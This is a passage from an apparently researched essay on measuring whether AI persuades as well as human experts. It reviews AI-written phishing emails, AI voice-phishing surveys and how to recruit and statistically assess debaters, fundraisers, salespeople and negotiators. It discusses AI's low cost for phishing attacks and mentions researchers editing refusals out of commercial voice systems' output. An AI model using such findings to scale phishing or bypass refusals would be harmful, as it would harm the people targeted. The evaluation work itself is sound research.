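The human benchmark looks even less stable when compared with the previous year's. In a 2023 experiment with 112 participants, summarised by Czybik and colleagues, GPT-4's emails drew clicks from up to 44% of recipients, while emails by humans who used psychological techniques reached 79%. The later researchers describe the tie at 54% as a significant improvement in AI. But the AI's best result rose by 10 percentage points while the human result fell by 25, so over two-thirds of the gap closed because the human emails did worse. The two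 experiments used different recipients and messages, so the fall doesn't mean that experts became less skilled. It does mean that one cannot treat "human expert level" as a fixed line that AI crossed between 2023 and 2024.

Human editing provides a further, weaker comparison. A fourth group received AI emails that a person could correct first, and 56% clicked. The person changed the text in 48% of cases, mostly by one or a few words. The groups were so small that the study could have missed a considerable benefit or harm from editing.

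### Seven minutes per target

Czybik and colleagues found public information about 4,010 employees of the university and randomly chose 100 of them to receive emails written by a human, while 3,310 received personalised AI emails. The human and the AI had the same task, worked from the same information and chose from the same set of fictitious senders. The difference in click rates therefore depends much less on unequal information than it did in the earlier study.

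Among delivered emails, the human writer's click rate was 13.9 percentage points higher than the AI system's, with a 95% interval from about 5.3 to 22.4. This is good evidence that the human writer did better than this AI system with these recipients. All recipients had received a warning that phishing training was coming, which probably lowered both click rates. The researchers also exempted their server from the university's spam filter, so the study tested how well the emails persuaded people, not whether they could get past the filter.

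However, one person wrote all 100 human emails. A second senior researcher might have drawn clicks from 15% of recipients or 35%, and the interval doesn't account for this variation between writers. The writer, described as "a senior researcher with expertise in phishing and security research", also does not appear to have been a professional attacker. Such a researcher knows how attacks work but may rarely have had to write one that succeeds.

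Czybik and colleagues treat the human result of 24.2% as an upper bound on what more advanced AI models could achieve, which seems too strong. The result came from one knowledgeable person who had five minutes to research each target and two minutes to write, whereas IBM's phishing team reported needing about 16 hours for a single email. An experienced tester with an afternoon per target might do much better, and there is no obvious reason why an AI could not do so too.

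The AI side was also handicapped, because the researchers ran everything on local models to protect privacy and to imitate an attacker who avoids online services. A 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 extracted the information (parameters are the numbers a model learns in training), and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote the profiles. Phi-4, also with 14 billion parameters and given extra training on examples, chose the sender and wrote the email. The leading commercial systems are far more capable. In a small trial with consenting people, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models.

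These models also did worse when they had the most information about a recipient. When Czybik and colleagues divided the recipients by the length of their profiles, the AI's emails drew clicks from 12.7% of the people with the shortest profiles, 12.1% of the middle group and only 6.3% of those with the longest. The emails based on long profiles reused fewer concrete details and matched the person's actual interests less closely. A human writer can pick out the one fact that matters, which may explain part of the human lead. Current frontier models may not have the same weakness, so it should be tested rather than assumed.

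AI looks much better in the study's second human comparison than in the first. Generic AI-written emails drew clicks from 3.7% of recipients, and a human-written one drew clicks from 4.1%. But the human-written email was a password-reset template that the university had already used in training and the researchers had adapted to another service. The few recipients who answered a survey found it less plausible than the AI's email, perhaps because it looked familiar. Nobody on the human side was trying to write the best possible message, so the near-tie only shows how AI compares with a recycled template.

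An attacker might choose AI even when a human writes better emails. At seven minutes per email, the researcher produced about two clicks per hour of work. The AI cost roughly 3 cents per email, or about 30 cents per click. An AI that is less persuasive than an expert can therefore still be a serious threat. Researchers can warn about cheap attacks without claiming that AI matches experts at persuasion.

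### A vendor's red team

Hoxhunt, a company that sells anti-phishing training, came closer to professional practice by comparing AI-written phishing simulations with ones by its own human red team. According to the company, the AI was 31% less effective than the humans in 2023 and 10% less effective in November 2024, but 24% more effective in March 2025.

These figures are relative, so they can sound larger than they are. If 2% of employees fell for the human emails, an AI that was 24% more effective would fool about 2.5%, or one more person in every 200. That is a meaningful gain for an attacker who sends a million messages, but it does not suggest that the AI has a kind of persuasive power the red team lacks.

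The human writers produce phishing simulations for work, so the series gives more direct evidence about whether AI can replace professionals than a comparison with an academic's email does. But Hoxhunt chose the writers, built the AI system, ran the tests and sells protection against the threat the results describe. The figures may be accurate, but outsiders should treat them as a vendor's own account until someone independent has checked how recipients were assigned, how many people wrote the human emails and how long each writer had. Hoxhunt also has an incentive to improve its AI between rounds. If it gave the human team no similar opportunity to improve, the trend would reflect the extra effort put into the AI system as well as advances in AI.

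### Human voices in the 2026 vishing survey

The largest recent comparison for phone calls is *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, in which Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,100 US adults. They presented recordings or transcripts of scam calls made with six AI voice systems, along with human baselines. They report that some AI voices, most notably Sesame, received ratings comparable to human voices or sometimes slightly better.

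Heiding and colleagues write of "human baselines" in their abstract, and Help Net Security's *The script, not the voice, is what makes AI voice phishing work* (2026) refers to "human callers". Neither describes the speakers as having experience in fraud, penetration testing or any other kind of persuasion by phone, so these descriptions do not support a claim that AI matches human scammers. The speakers may have been skilled, but without evidence of that, "human voices" is the accurate term.

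The format also removed much of what a phone-based social engineer does, because a recording cannot answer a question, calm a suspicious listener or try another approach. A caller who excels at improvising would have had little chance to show it. Help Net Security also points out that participants were judging somebody else's call, without a ringing phone or any adrenaline.

Judging by the survey's results, the words probably mattered a great deal. Participants rated each caller on several qualities, and each one-step increase in persuasiveness multiplied the odds of compliance by 2.58. If one listener in six would comply at a given rating, about one in three would at the next. How human the voice sounded had no independent effect. Help Net Security concludes that the script is what persuades people. The ratings don't quite support this, because the same people rated the caller and said whether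 they would comply, and someone inclined to comply may call the caller persuasive for that reason. Still, if people and machines deliver much the same script, a tie is unsurprising, and the comparison mostly tests their voices rather than their skill at deciding what to say.

Poor delivery can weaken a human baseline too. The participants identified 70.3% of the AI voices as artificial, but they also mistook the human callers for machines about two-thirds of the time. In another experiment, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 listeners could not reliably tell human speakers from AI voices reading scam scripts. AI recordings with breathing and hesitation often passed as human, while listeners took monotonous or overly clean human recordings for AI. Someone reading a script in a flat voice is therefore a weak baseline, which AI could match without being good at vishing.

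The researchers also helped the AI systems by editing their recordings to remove refusals, disclaimers and the beeps that marked whose turn it was to speak. This is reasonable for a study of what attackers could do with voice systems, since a determined attacker might find a system without such obstacles. But the survey therefore compared human recordings with edited output from the commercial systems.

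The survey measured self-reported willingness, which is a further step away from an actual scam, and TechRadar stresses that nobody handed over money. Overall, 16.5% of participants said that they would or might comply. For a call in a cloned voice about a relative in distress, the figure was 36.1%, but only 6.5% answered "yes" and the rest were unsure. The participants were divided among 37 conditions. If these were about equal in size, each had roughly 110 people and the 36.1% is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way. A human-voiced request for a donation reached 32.6%, but it used a different story, so the gap between the two figures cannot show whether the AI or the human was more persuasive.

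Heiding and colleagues also calculate that, at a US wage of $34.55 an hour, vishing by human callers loses money, while several AI systems could make it profitable. Help Net Security objects that industrial scam operations in Southeast Asia pay far less and have run voice fraud on a large scale for years. The same objection applies to any study of AI replacing human scammers, because a worker in a scam compound costs much less than an American caller and may also be more practised than whoever recorded the human baseline.

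In a better test, researchers would recruit people who make such calls for a living and have them speak to targets live. They could also separate the effect of the plan from the effect of the speaker by using four groups of targets. A professional would call one group and an AI voice would call another, both following the professional's plan. The same professional and AI voice would call the other two groups using a plan by the AI. If the plan mattered more, researchers should recruit people who design the approach. If the speaker mattered more, they should recruit experienced callers, even ones who have always used somebody else's script.

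## Recruiting debaters, fundraisers, salespeople and negotiators

Debaters compete in public, so anyone can look up their results, while penetration testers' results are mostly in confidential reports. Fundraisers, salespeople and negotiators usually have recorded totals for donations, sales or savings, but the figures belong to their employers. In each trade, researchers need a record that someone other than the recruit can confirm, and a way to tell how much of the results came from the recruit's own persuasiveness.

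### Debaters

The 56 debaters in the Oxford–AISI study had competed for 8.9 years on average, and all had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four had been world champions and 11 continental champions. One version of the paper's abstract calls the group "world championship debaters", which could be misread as 56 world champions, but at least 41 had won neither title. They were still highly select, since only 16 people reach the semi-finals at a tournament with two semi-finals of four two-person teams.

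Debaters are fairly easy to find because they travel to the same tournaments year after year. For *Self-Persuasion*, a study of whether people come to believe what they argue, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) recruited four whole tournaments. They sponsored a significant share of each tournament's costs and paid debaters for completing surveys. They got 473 debaters from 58 countries, but had to leave the rules and procedures almost unchanged to avoid putting off elite debaters. A tournament is therefore a good place to recruit, but researchers will find it difficult to run a contest of their own design there.

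Most of these debaters were students, so few of them persuaded people for a living. Schwardmann and colleagues argue that their incentives nonetheless resemble those of professionals in politics and law, and note that many well-known politicians used to be debaters, including Boris Johnson and Margaret Thatcher. These examples are weak evidence that debaters can stand in for politicians, because thousands of people debate at university and very few later win elections. Winning also depends on a party, a reputation and years of public attention.

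Debaters reach a semi-final in teams of two, and one partner may have been much stronger, so individual speaker scores help in assessing each debater. For an article in the Monash Debating Review (2013), Emma Pierson collected 35,062 of these scores from the online records of 14 European and world championships. Each extra year of experience was associated with about 1.8 more points per round. Practice may explain this, or weaker debaters may give up sooner.

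Pierson also found that men scored 1.2 points more per round than women, and that differences in experience probably explained only part of the gap. Seventeen people judged at both the European and the world championships in 2013, and those who favoured one sex at the first event tended to favour it at the second. Researchers who recruit strictly by score may therefore miss some able women. This risk may be smaller among the top speakers, where the best women had recently scored higher than the best men, although Pierson had too few speakers at that level to be confident.

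A larger difficulty is that the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC) *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) requires judges to assess "how persuasive teams are according to the rules". Speakers have seven minutes, and judges ignore anything they add more than 15 seconds after that. The second team on each side must bring arguments that differ from the first team's. Opponents may interject for up to 15 seconds, but the interjection does not open a dialogue.

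Almost none of these conditions apply to a persuader in a text chat. Nobody penalises them for repeating their best argument, and the target can ask one question after another. Above all, debate judges decide which team argued best, so a speech can win without changing anyone's opinion, whereas the Oxford–AISI study measured only the change in the target's opinion.

The study gives little reason to think that debaters with more distinguished records are more persuasive in these conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the between-persuader spread (the standard deviation of true skill within a group) at zero for the debaters. The 56 debaters surely differed in skill, but each held only about 18 conversations, too few to reveal small differences. The world champions may have been somewhat better than the rest, but nobody has shown that they are worth paying extra for in this kind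 of contest.

There is still a good case for recruiting debaters when the subject is public policy. They get 15 minutes to prepare, and the only electronic aids they may normally use are stopwatches and offline dictionaries, so they have to recall and organise evidence quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited them for this skill because earlier research had found fact-dense conversations especially effective at changing views on policy. In their own data, human persuaders who made more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, although the claims may not have caused the difference.

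It is less clear how much of the debaters' skill carried over to typing. At an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute, a seven-minute speech runs to about 1,050 words. The debaters' typed replies averaged 54 words, or roughly 320 over six turns. Before coaching, they made only about three checkable claims per conversation, a figure inferred from the reported rise of 1.6 claims, or 54%, after coaching. An AI that had to write at similar length and speed made about 12, so slow typing cannot fully explain why the debaters made so few. They may have used their limited words for something other than evidence.

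The debaters did better than the study's other human groups, but unlike them, they had paid time for research and voted on which policy stances everyone would argue. Choosing the stances may have helped them, since Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters score higher when they happen to agree with the side they are assigned. The laypeople and canvassers had to argue for stances that others had picked, so the debaters' lead over them doesn't measure the effect of debate training alone.

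### Fundraisers

Fundraisers are easiest to reach through the firms that employ them. In the Oxford–AISI study, 19 canvassers from the firm AppcoUK argued about policy and 18 asked for donations to Save the Children. The study's participant totals imply that these were only 20 people, 17 of whom took part in both experiments. The canvasser results therefore come from a small group at one firm, and a firm with different hiring or training might have supplied better or worse canvassers.

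Their description as experts is based on two numbers: their median of about 10,000 career conversations, and the £824,297 that the firm raised for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Only the first number describes the individuals, and it counts attempts, not successes, so it would be the same for someone who had failed in 9,900 of those conversations.

The second number, which works out at about £36.50 per donor, describes the firm and shows that AppcoUK could run a real campaign for this charity. It doesn't include how many people said no, so the success rate is unknown. The 22,583 donors could have come from 100,000 conversations, a rate of about 23%, or from a million, about 2%. It also doesn't show who brought the donors in. A few excellent canvassers may have found a large share of them, and since the experiments began in October 2025, some of the recruits may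 have joined after the campaign ended.

Researchers who want evidence about individuals should ask the firm for each recruit's own conversations and donors. Fundraisers' records have one great strength here, which is their length. Suppose that two canvassers have each held 10,000 conversations, and that one signed up 3% of people and the other 4%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 10,000 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0026, or 0.26 percentage points.

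The gap is almost four times that size, so luck is a very unlikely explanation, but richer streets could easily account for it. Counting more conversations would not remove this bias, because a canvasser who always works in generous neighbourhoods will continue to look better than they are. Comparing each canvasser with colleagues who worked in the same area during the same weeks would remove much of it. The researchers should also ask how many donors cancelled soon afterwards, since a canvasser who badgers people into signing up may look excellent on the day.

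A fundraising record also fits the donation experiment much better than the policy experiment, because fundraisers and participants in the donation experiment both try to get people to give money. Hackenburg and colleagues justify testing canvassers on policy by citing field experiments in which canvassers produced lasting changes in political attitudes. But those canvassers had set out to change people's views, while AppcoUK's record is in raising money. Someone who is good at turning existing sympathy for a children's charity into a donation may have no special talent for changing a stranger's mind about UK policy.

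Even there, the canvassers had to type, and they did not have to persuade anyone to start a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that a canvasser on the doorstep has to get a person's attention before the door closes, while people in an experiment have already agreed to give theirs. Getting that attention can be most of a canvasser's work. He cites a 2026 US campaign in which only 1.7% of the voters it targeted by text replied to its chatbots.

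A canvasser's number of donors per door depends on both the ability to get people talking and the ability to persuade them. Donors per conversation is closer to what a paid chat tests, but a canvasser who gives up quickly on reluctant people will have a high rate because they talk mainly to friendly ones. It is best to ask for both figures.

### Salespeople

Salespeople are one of the untested groups that Hackenburg and colleagues think might do better. They seem worth recruiting because their employers measure their results and many of them earn more when they persuade more. But sales figures also depend on a good deal besides persuasion, and the invented example below shows how badly they can mislead. Two salespeople, A and B, sell the same product by phone, and each speaks to 1,000 people. Most of the people A calls had asked the company to ring them, while most of the people B calls had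 not.

| | Salesperson A | Salesperson B |
|---|---|---|
| People who had asked for a call | 280 sales from 800 calls (35%) | 80 sales from 200 calls (40%) |
| People who had not asked | 20 sales from 200 calls (10%) | 120 sales from 800 calls (15%) |
| All calls | 300 sales (30%) | 200 sales (20%) |
| Expected rate with an even mix of calls | 22.5% | 27.5% |

A sells 50% more than B and would probably win the company's prize for best salesperson, but only because A has an easier list. B does better with both kinds of customer. The last row corrects for this by calculating how each would have done if half their calls had gone to each kind. Researchers can make this correction only if the company recorded where each customer came from. They should also ask how the company assigns the easier customers, because if a manager gives the best leads to a favourite or to last year's winner, the same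 person will keep winning.

Territory and product also distort sales records. Someone who sells accounting software in London has more potential customers than someone who sells it in a small town, and both will sell more in a year when a change in tax law forces every business to buy some. It is fairer to compare salespeople with colleagues who sold the same product in similar places over the same months. Researchers could also look for people who have changed territory. If a salesperson's sales stay high in the new area and their replacement's sales fall in the old one, skill is a likely reason. If the replacement does just as well, the territory probably explains the high sales. When no better measure is available, researchers can use percentage of quota as a rough substitute, but its fairness depends on how fairly the manager set the quota.

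Records of large contracts are also short. Suppose one person wins five of ten bids in a year and another wins three. The standard error of the difference is about 21 percentage points, slightly more than the 20-point gap itself, so the two could easily be equally good. The size of the contracts adds to the problem, because one very large customer can account for most of a year's revenue. Someone who sells cheap subscriptions may therefore be able to supply much stronger evidence of skill than someone who sells aircraft engines, despite having a less impressive job title.

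For these reasons, the best place to recruit is probably a company that sells by phone or live chat and passes each new customer to whichever employee is free. Over thousands of conversations, this comes close to assigning customers at random, as long as nobody can choose who gets which customer. The company also has logs, so researchers do not have to rely on what recruits say about themselves. Live-chat staff are especially suitable because they already persuade by typing. Researchers could even run a field trial there to compare AI with staff doing their normal work.

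It is hard to predict how well salespeople would do in a contest about policy. Asking questions and listening before making their case might help them, but the Oxford–AISI study gives a mild reason for doubt. Human persuaders in that study reported relying more on stories, the target's values or attentive questioning than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and these were no more persuasive than the conversations that relied on facts. However, none of the persuaders had been recruited for their skill at selling, and a method that doesn't help a debater might work well for a salesperson who has used it every day for ten years.

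### Negotiators

With negotiators there is a more basic question, which is whether some people are reliably better than others at all. A deal depends on both parties, so a good result may reflect a weak opponent. Researchers can separate the two by having everyone negotiate with several people. Each score is then the sum of five parts:

score = average for the exercise + negotiator's skill + counterpart's effect + fit between the two + luck.

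Nobody can separate the last four parts if a negotiator faces only one counterpart. But if each negotiator faces several, those who do well against nearly all of them must owe at least some of their success to themselves.

Harvard Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?* describes an experiment by Hillary Anger Elfenbein and her colleagues. They divided nearly 150 MBA students into groups of four or five, and each student negotiated once with every other member of the group. The exercises included a merger and the purchase of a car. The researchers scored how much value each student claimed and created, and consistent differences between individuals accounted for 46% of the variation.

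The individual's 46% is a large share for a single conversation between two people, but more than half of the variation came from elsewhere, so one excellent deal is weak evidence of talent. If the other 54% varied independently from one negotiation to the next, averaging four results would raise the individual's share to about 77%. A recruiter should therefore prefer someone with good results against several different counterparts to someone with one famous success.

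Research offers little support for using personality tests to select candidates. Elfenbein (2021), in *Individual differences in negotiation*, acknowledges that the evidence linking individual differences to performance has been relatively weak, although intuition suggests that they should matter. Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft, in *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners*, likewise refer to decades of null and inconsistent findings on personality. These findings are compatible with the 46% from the experiment with MBA students, which measured consistency directly and didn't have to identify what made the better negotiators better. A personality study detects a difference only if the researchers have chosen the right trait and can measure it. Recruiters therefore have some reason to believe that negotiating skill exists, and should look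 for it in people's results.

It is uncertain how far the 46% applies to professionals. The students probably included both beginners and people with years of business experience. Professionals may differ less in skill because employers have already selected them, in which case counterparts and luck would matter more. The students' exercises also had known scores, which real deals rarely have.

Outside the classroom, people also have some choice about whom they negotiate with, and Elfenbein includes this choice in her model of how both parties shape the result. A firm may send its best negotiator to its most difficult supplier, which makes that negotiator's results look poor, or a nervous supplier may settle early on hearing who is coming. *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, by Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues, points out that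 a person's characteristics may suit them to one particular counterpart without making them better in general. A buyer who has dealt with the same three suppliers for 15 years may be excellent with those three and ordinary with anyone else.

Procurement departments, trade unions and law firms employ experienced negotiators, but the usual measure of their success, how far the other side moved from its opening offer, is easy to inflate. A buyer might report saving £1 million because the supplier opened at £5 million and settled for £4 million, but if the supplier had expected £4 million all along, any competent buyer would have saved as much. A better measure is the final price compared with what other buyers paid for similar goods at about the same time. Where those prices are secret, researchers could give every candidate the same case and have each one negotiate against the same opponents,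 so that no candidate benefits from facing easier ones.

Even negotiators whose skill has been measured well may have little use for it in some contests. Much of negotiating is working out what the other side wants and trading for it, but in a chat about policy, the persuader has nothing to trade. A task in which both sides can offer something, such as agreeing on a price, would be a fairer test of whether negotiators are better than an AI.

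### Evidence to request

A researcher who can get only part of what the table lists should give priority to results that come with a fair comparison.

| Trade | Ask for | Check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Competition results and individual speaker scores over several years | Which stage they reached and with which partner; whether they have ever tried to change the views of ordinary people |
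| Fundraisers | Each person's doors, conversations, donors and early cancellations, from the employer's records | How colleagues did in the same area and weeks; whether the cause and medium match the study's |
| Salespeople | Sales per customer contacted, by product, territory and source of customer | Who hands out the leads; how colleagues did with similar ones; how many sales the customers cancelled |
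| Negotiators | Results from several deals with different counterparts | What other people achieved in similar deals; who chose the cases; what the negotiator had authority to offer |

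## Testing recruits' skill and deciding how many to hire

Researchers can test candidates' skill by having them try the contest's own task and measuring the results, since a canvasser's donation record or a debater's trophy shows how someone did at a different task. Such a test is simple to arrange in a text chat, but it takes far more conversations than one might expect, because how much a target's opinion changes depends mostly on the target and on luck.

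### The Oxford–AISI tournament

Hackenburg and colleagues wanted to know whether some people consistently outperform their peers at persuasion, as "superforecasters" do at predicting events. They preregistered and ran a selection tournament, in which they measured participants' persuasiveness in each round and advanced only the best performers.

The entrants were 1,154 Prolific workers, in proportions that matched the UK population. They tried to change the policy views of 2,634 other people, using the same task and platform as the main experiment. The tournament had four rounds over three weeks, with 9,475 conversations. After each round, the researchers kept the entrants with the highest estimated persuasive ability. They invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, where 87 competed.

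Eliminating people early saves effort. Each worker who passed had about 13 conversations, which took around three hours in total, while the average entrant had eight. Giving every entrant 13 would have required about 15,000 conversations, over 50% more than actually took place.

### Why winners' scores are too high

A candidate's average score depends on both skill and luck, so choosing the highest scorers selects for both. Someone who happened to meet several open-minded targets is more likely to advance than an equally skilled person who met stubborn ones.

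Let σ be the standard deviation of a persuader's results from one conversation to the next. The calculations below assume σ = 20 points on the 0–100 attitude scale, because the confidence intervals in the Oxford–AISI study imply a value between about 18 and 21. The standard error of one persuader's average over 13 conversations is then 20/√13, or about 5.5 points.

If all 1,154 entrants were equally persuasive and had 13 conversations each, the top tenth would still score almost 10 points above the average by luck alone, which is more than the AI's lead over random laypeople. Researchers could mistake these 115 people for exceptional persuaders, but the group's lead would disappear in its next set of conversations.

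Fresh trials avoid the bias from selecting people by their scores, because luck in one set of conversations does not carry over to the next. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the selected workers' effect in 993 conversations held after the tournament, so their estimate is free of the bias that the tournament scores would have had.

The same bias affects any search for a star after a contest. Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for it by pulling each person's score towards the average for their group, and pulling harder when the person had few conversations. After this adjustment, the highest human estimate was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. They also repeated the analysis without it, and three of 318 estimates were then significantly above the AI's. (There are more estimates than people because 43 debaters have one from before coaching and one from after.)

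Hackenburg and colleagues attribute these three to chance because they expect chance to produce about 16, a figure that assumes every human was truly as persuasive as the AI. Most were much less persuasive, so with σ = 20, luck alone should produce about one. Three is still too few to show that anyone beat the AI. To test whether any of the three did, researchers would have to give them a few hundred more conversations with new targets.

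### How many conversations it takes to measure one person

Reliability is the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects true differences in skill. If τ is the between-persuader spread and n is the number of conversations per person, then

R = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

Health insurers have the same difficulty when they rate doctors by patients' results. Healthcare Economist (2012), a health policy website, gives this formula for rating doctors and compares reliability to a signal-to-noise ratio. It draws on Adams's tutorial *The Reliability of Provider Profiling*.

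Suppose that the spread is 3 points. After 13 conversations each,

R = 9 / (9 + 400/13) ≈ 0.23,

so 77% of the variation in scores would be luck. To reach a reliability of 0.8, each person would need about 178 conversations. The table repeats the calculation for smaller spreads. It assumes that skill and luck both follow normal distributions, and "top tenth" means the top tenth by score after 13 conversations.

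| Assumed spread (τ) | R after 13 conversations | True lead of the top tenth over the average | Share of them truly in the top tenth | Conversations per person for R = 0.8 | Time at 14 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.23 | 2.5 points | 31% | 178 | 42 hours |
| 2 points | 0.12 | 1.2 points | 24% | 400 | 93 hours |
| 0.7 points | 0.02 | 0.15 points | 14% | about 3,300 | about 760 hours |

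The 0.7 in the last row is Hackenburg and colleagues' pooled estimate of the spread within their groups. If it is right, measuring one persuader well would take more than four months of full-time conversation. But the estimate is uncertain. They also put the chance that a new selected worker would exceed the AI at 0.09%, which implies a spread of about 2 points among selected workers. A rough calculation from the numbers of people and conversations suggests that a spread of 2 points in every group is plausible, while 3 would be surprising. The tournament's entrants may have differed more from one another than the people in these groups did, because nobody had yet removed the weak ones.

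If the spread really is below one point, nobody can tell good persuaders from bad ones, but it hardly matters because the best and worst are nearly equal. Choosing people badly does more harm when the spread is 2 or 3 points, because a short trial misses many of the best candidates and their absence would noticeably lower the group's average.

Doctors' ratings are about as noisy as persuaders' would be. Healthcare Economist's *Why physician report cards don't work* (2009) describes research on diabetic patients in which differences between doctors accounted for 4% or less of the variation in measures such as blood sugar control. With a spread of 3 points, differences between persuaders would account for about 2% of the variation between single conversations. Doctors could improve their ratings by dropping their one to three sickest patients. A persuader could improve theirs by letting a hostile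 target lose interest and leave, so researchers should count every assigned target, perhaps by treating those who leave as unmoved.

Even a measure with a reliability of 0.8 can misclassify many people. According to Healthcare Economist's *Can we accurately classify physicians as high vs low quality* (2016), measures with reliabilities above 0.70 can misclassify 20% or more of doctors, and measures above 0.90 can misclassify more than 10%. In the persuasion example, about a third of the recruits ranked in the top tenth would not belong there even after 178 conversations each. Researchers can therefore use a trial to select a group that is better on average long before they can identify the best individuals.

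The skill may also vary more in some trades than in others. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a similar argument among psychologists about detecting lies. O'Sullivan and Ekman found that a minority of psychotherapists and police officers were very accurate at spotting the kinds of lies they met at work. Bond and DePaulo disagreed. They estimated how much people's scores would vary on an infinitely long test, to remove the errors that come from asking for only a few judgements. O'Sullivan maintained that the differences are significant "if you pick your subjects appropriately".

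For persuasion, both sides of that argument support a long trial with candidates whose trade matches the task. A spread of 0.7 points among crowdworkers and debaters who typed about policy is weak evidence about the spread among phone-based social engineers on live calls. Their spread might be much larger, because one suspicious question can end a call if the caller has no good answer.

Researchers can also reduce the noise by having each target talk to several persuaders, as in the tournament, where targets had 3.6 conversations on average. A statistical model can then estimate how easily each target changes their mind and adjust the persuaders' scores accordingly. Halving σ would cut the number of conversations needed to a quarter.

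### What selection achieved

The selected workers moved attitudes by 7.2 points relative to the control and the randomly chosen workers by 4.7, which makes the selected group about 50% more persuasive. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for the 2.5-point gap is roughly 0.8 to 4.2, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Selection alone could explain all of this gap or almost none of it. If the entrants' spread was 3 points, picking the top tenth after 13 conversations would yield a true lead of about 2.5 points, the same as the observed gap. If the spread was 0.7 points, the true lead would be only 0.15 points. Both estimates are probably a little high, because the tournament eliminated many people after fewer than 13 conversations.

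Unlike the random workers, the selected ones had also practised on real targets. They had four days' notice, twice the hourly pay and a chance at prizes of up to £1,000 instead of £10. They were probably also more motivated than the average crowdworker, since they had stayed in a tournament for three weeks. But the practice may have taught them less than one would expect, because Hackenburg and colleagues gave them no feedback on how persuasive they had been.

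The cause of the gap matters little for the comparison with AI, because a human group that does better is harder to beat whether its members are talented, practised or well paid. But it matters a great deal to a researcher with a limited budget. If practice and pay produced most of the gain, preparing 87 random people well would be much cheaper than holding a tournament for 1,154.

Researchers could separate these explanations by choosing about 90 entrants at random at the start and keeping them in the tournament whatever they scored. If these entrants had the same practice, notice and pay as the winners, any remaining gap between the two groups would come from selection.

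### More experts or more conversations

Most claims about AI and experts concern a group's average, which researchers can measure much more easily than one person's skill. If k experts have n conversations each, the standard error of their average is

√(τ²/k + σ²/(kn)).

The term τ²/k reflects which experts happened to take part, and only hiring more experts reduces it. The term σ²/(kn) reflects luck in the conversations, and it shrinks as the total number of conversations grows.

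The policy experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues show how the two terms interact. Their 19 canvassers had about 51 conversations each, or 975 in total, while the 87 selected workers had about 11 each, or 993 in total. Because the totals are nearly equal, chance differences between conversations add about the same uncertainty to both averages. If the spread in skill is 0.7 points, the standard errors are almost the same, at 0.66 for the canvassers and 0.64 for the workers. If it is 3 points, the canvassers' average is clearly less certain, with a standard error of 0.94 compared with 0.71, because an unusually good or bad canvasser has more influence in a group of 19.

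With a spread of 3 points, doubling the number of conversations each of the 19 canvassers has would reduce the standard error from 0.94 to 0.82. Dividing the original 975 conversations among 38 canvassers would reduce it slightly more, to 0.80. With only 19 canvassers, the standard error cannot fall below 0.69, no matter how many conversations they have.

Finding and briefing an expert costs money, however. If this costs a per expert and each conversation costs b, the most precise result for a given budget comes from about

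n = (σ/τ) × √(a/b)

conversations per expert. Suppose that recruitment costs £300 per expert and a conversation costs £33, which is what 14 minutes cost at the canvassers' rate of £140 an hour. The best number is then about 20 conversations each if the spread is 3 points, and about 86 if it is 0.7. The canvassers' 51 lies between the two, a reasonable choice for researchers who do not know the spread.

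The next table gives the number of experts needed for a standard error of 0.7 points, which means a 95% interval of about 1.4 points either side of the group's average. It leaves out the uncertainty in the AI's score, which researchers can usually make small by running more AI conversations.

| Conversations per expert | Experts needed if τ = 0.7 | If τ = 2 | If τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83 | 90 | 100 |
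| 50 | 18 | 25 | 35 |
| 200 | 6 | 13 | 23 |

Researchers seldom know the spread of skill in a new pool, and they can't estimate it if they hire too few people. Even if three experts' true skill were known exactly, the 95% interval for the spread in their profession would run from about half to more than six times the spread among the three. With 20 experts, it would run from about 0.8 to 1.5 times. The apparent efficiency of hiring six experts for 200 conversations each therefore depends on an assumption about the spread that six people can barely test.

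Planning for a large spread is safer. In the row for 50 conversations, hiring 35 experts means paying for 17 more people than necessary if the spread turns out to be small. But if a researcher hires 18 and the spread is 3 points, the standard error is about 0.97 instead of 0.7, and the researcher may not notice.

### When one message stands for a profession

If only one expert takes part, the error is at least τ, however many targets that person meets. The result may be very precise for that expert, but the study has sampled only one member of the profession.

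The same writer produces some good emails and some poor ones, which adds another source of variation. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) accounted for this variation in AI-written political messages. It estimated each message's effect against a control, then treated the messages as a sample from a wider population (a "random effect") instead of assuming that all were equally persuasive. Human messages need the same treatment if the conclusion is about human writers in general.

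Suppose that k writers each produce m messages and that r people receive each message. If ω is the spread between messages by the same writer, the standard error is

√(τ²/k + ω²/(km) + σ²/(kmr)).

The table applies this to an invented phishing test with a click rate of about 20%. Writers differ by 5 percentage points (τ), emails by the same writer differ by 8 points (ω), and the noise from each recipient is 40 points (σ).

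| Human side of the test | Total recipients | Standard error (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 writer, 1 email | 100 | 10.2 |
| 1 writer, 1 email | 10,000 | 9.4 |
| 1 writer, 100 emails, one recipient each | 100 | 6.5 |
| 20 writers, 5 emails each, one recipient per email | 100 | 4.2 |
| 20 writers, 5 emails each, 20 recipients per email | 2,000 | 1.6 |

Sending 100 people different emails from 20 writers provides much better evidence about the profession than sending 10,000 people the same email. The 2024 phishing study used a single human email, so it resembles the first row, but with even fewer recipients. The later university study used 100 emails by one researcher, so it resembles the third row.

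If one email goes to 10,000 recipients, a standard error based on the recipients alone would be 0.4 percentage points, but the true uncertainty about the profession is 9.4 percentage points. This problem is smaller for the AI if the claim concerns one particular system and that system writes a new message for each recipient. If the claim is about AI in general, researchers need several systems for the same reason they need several writers.

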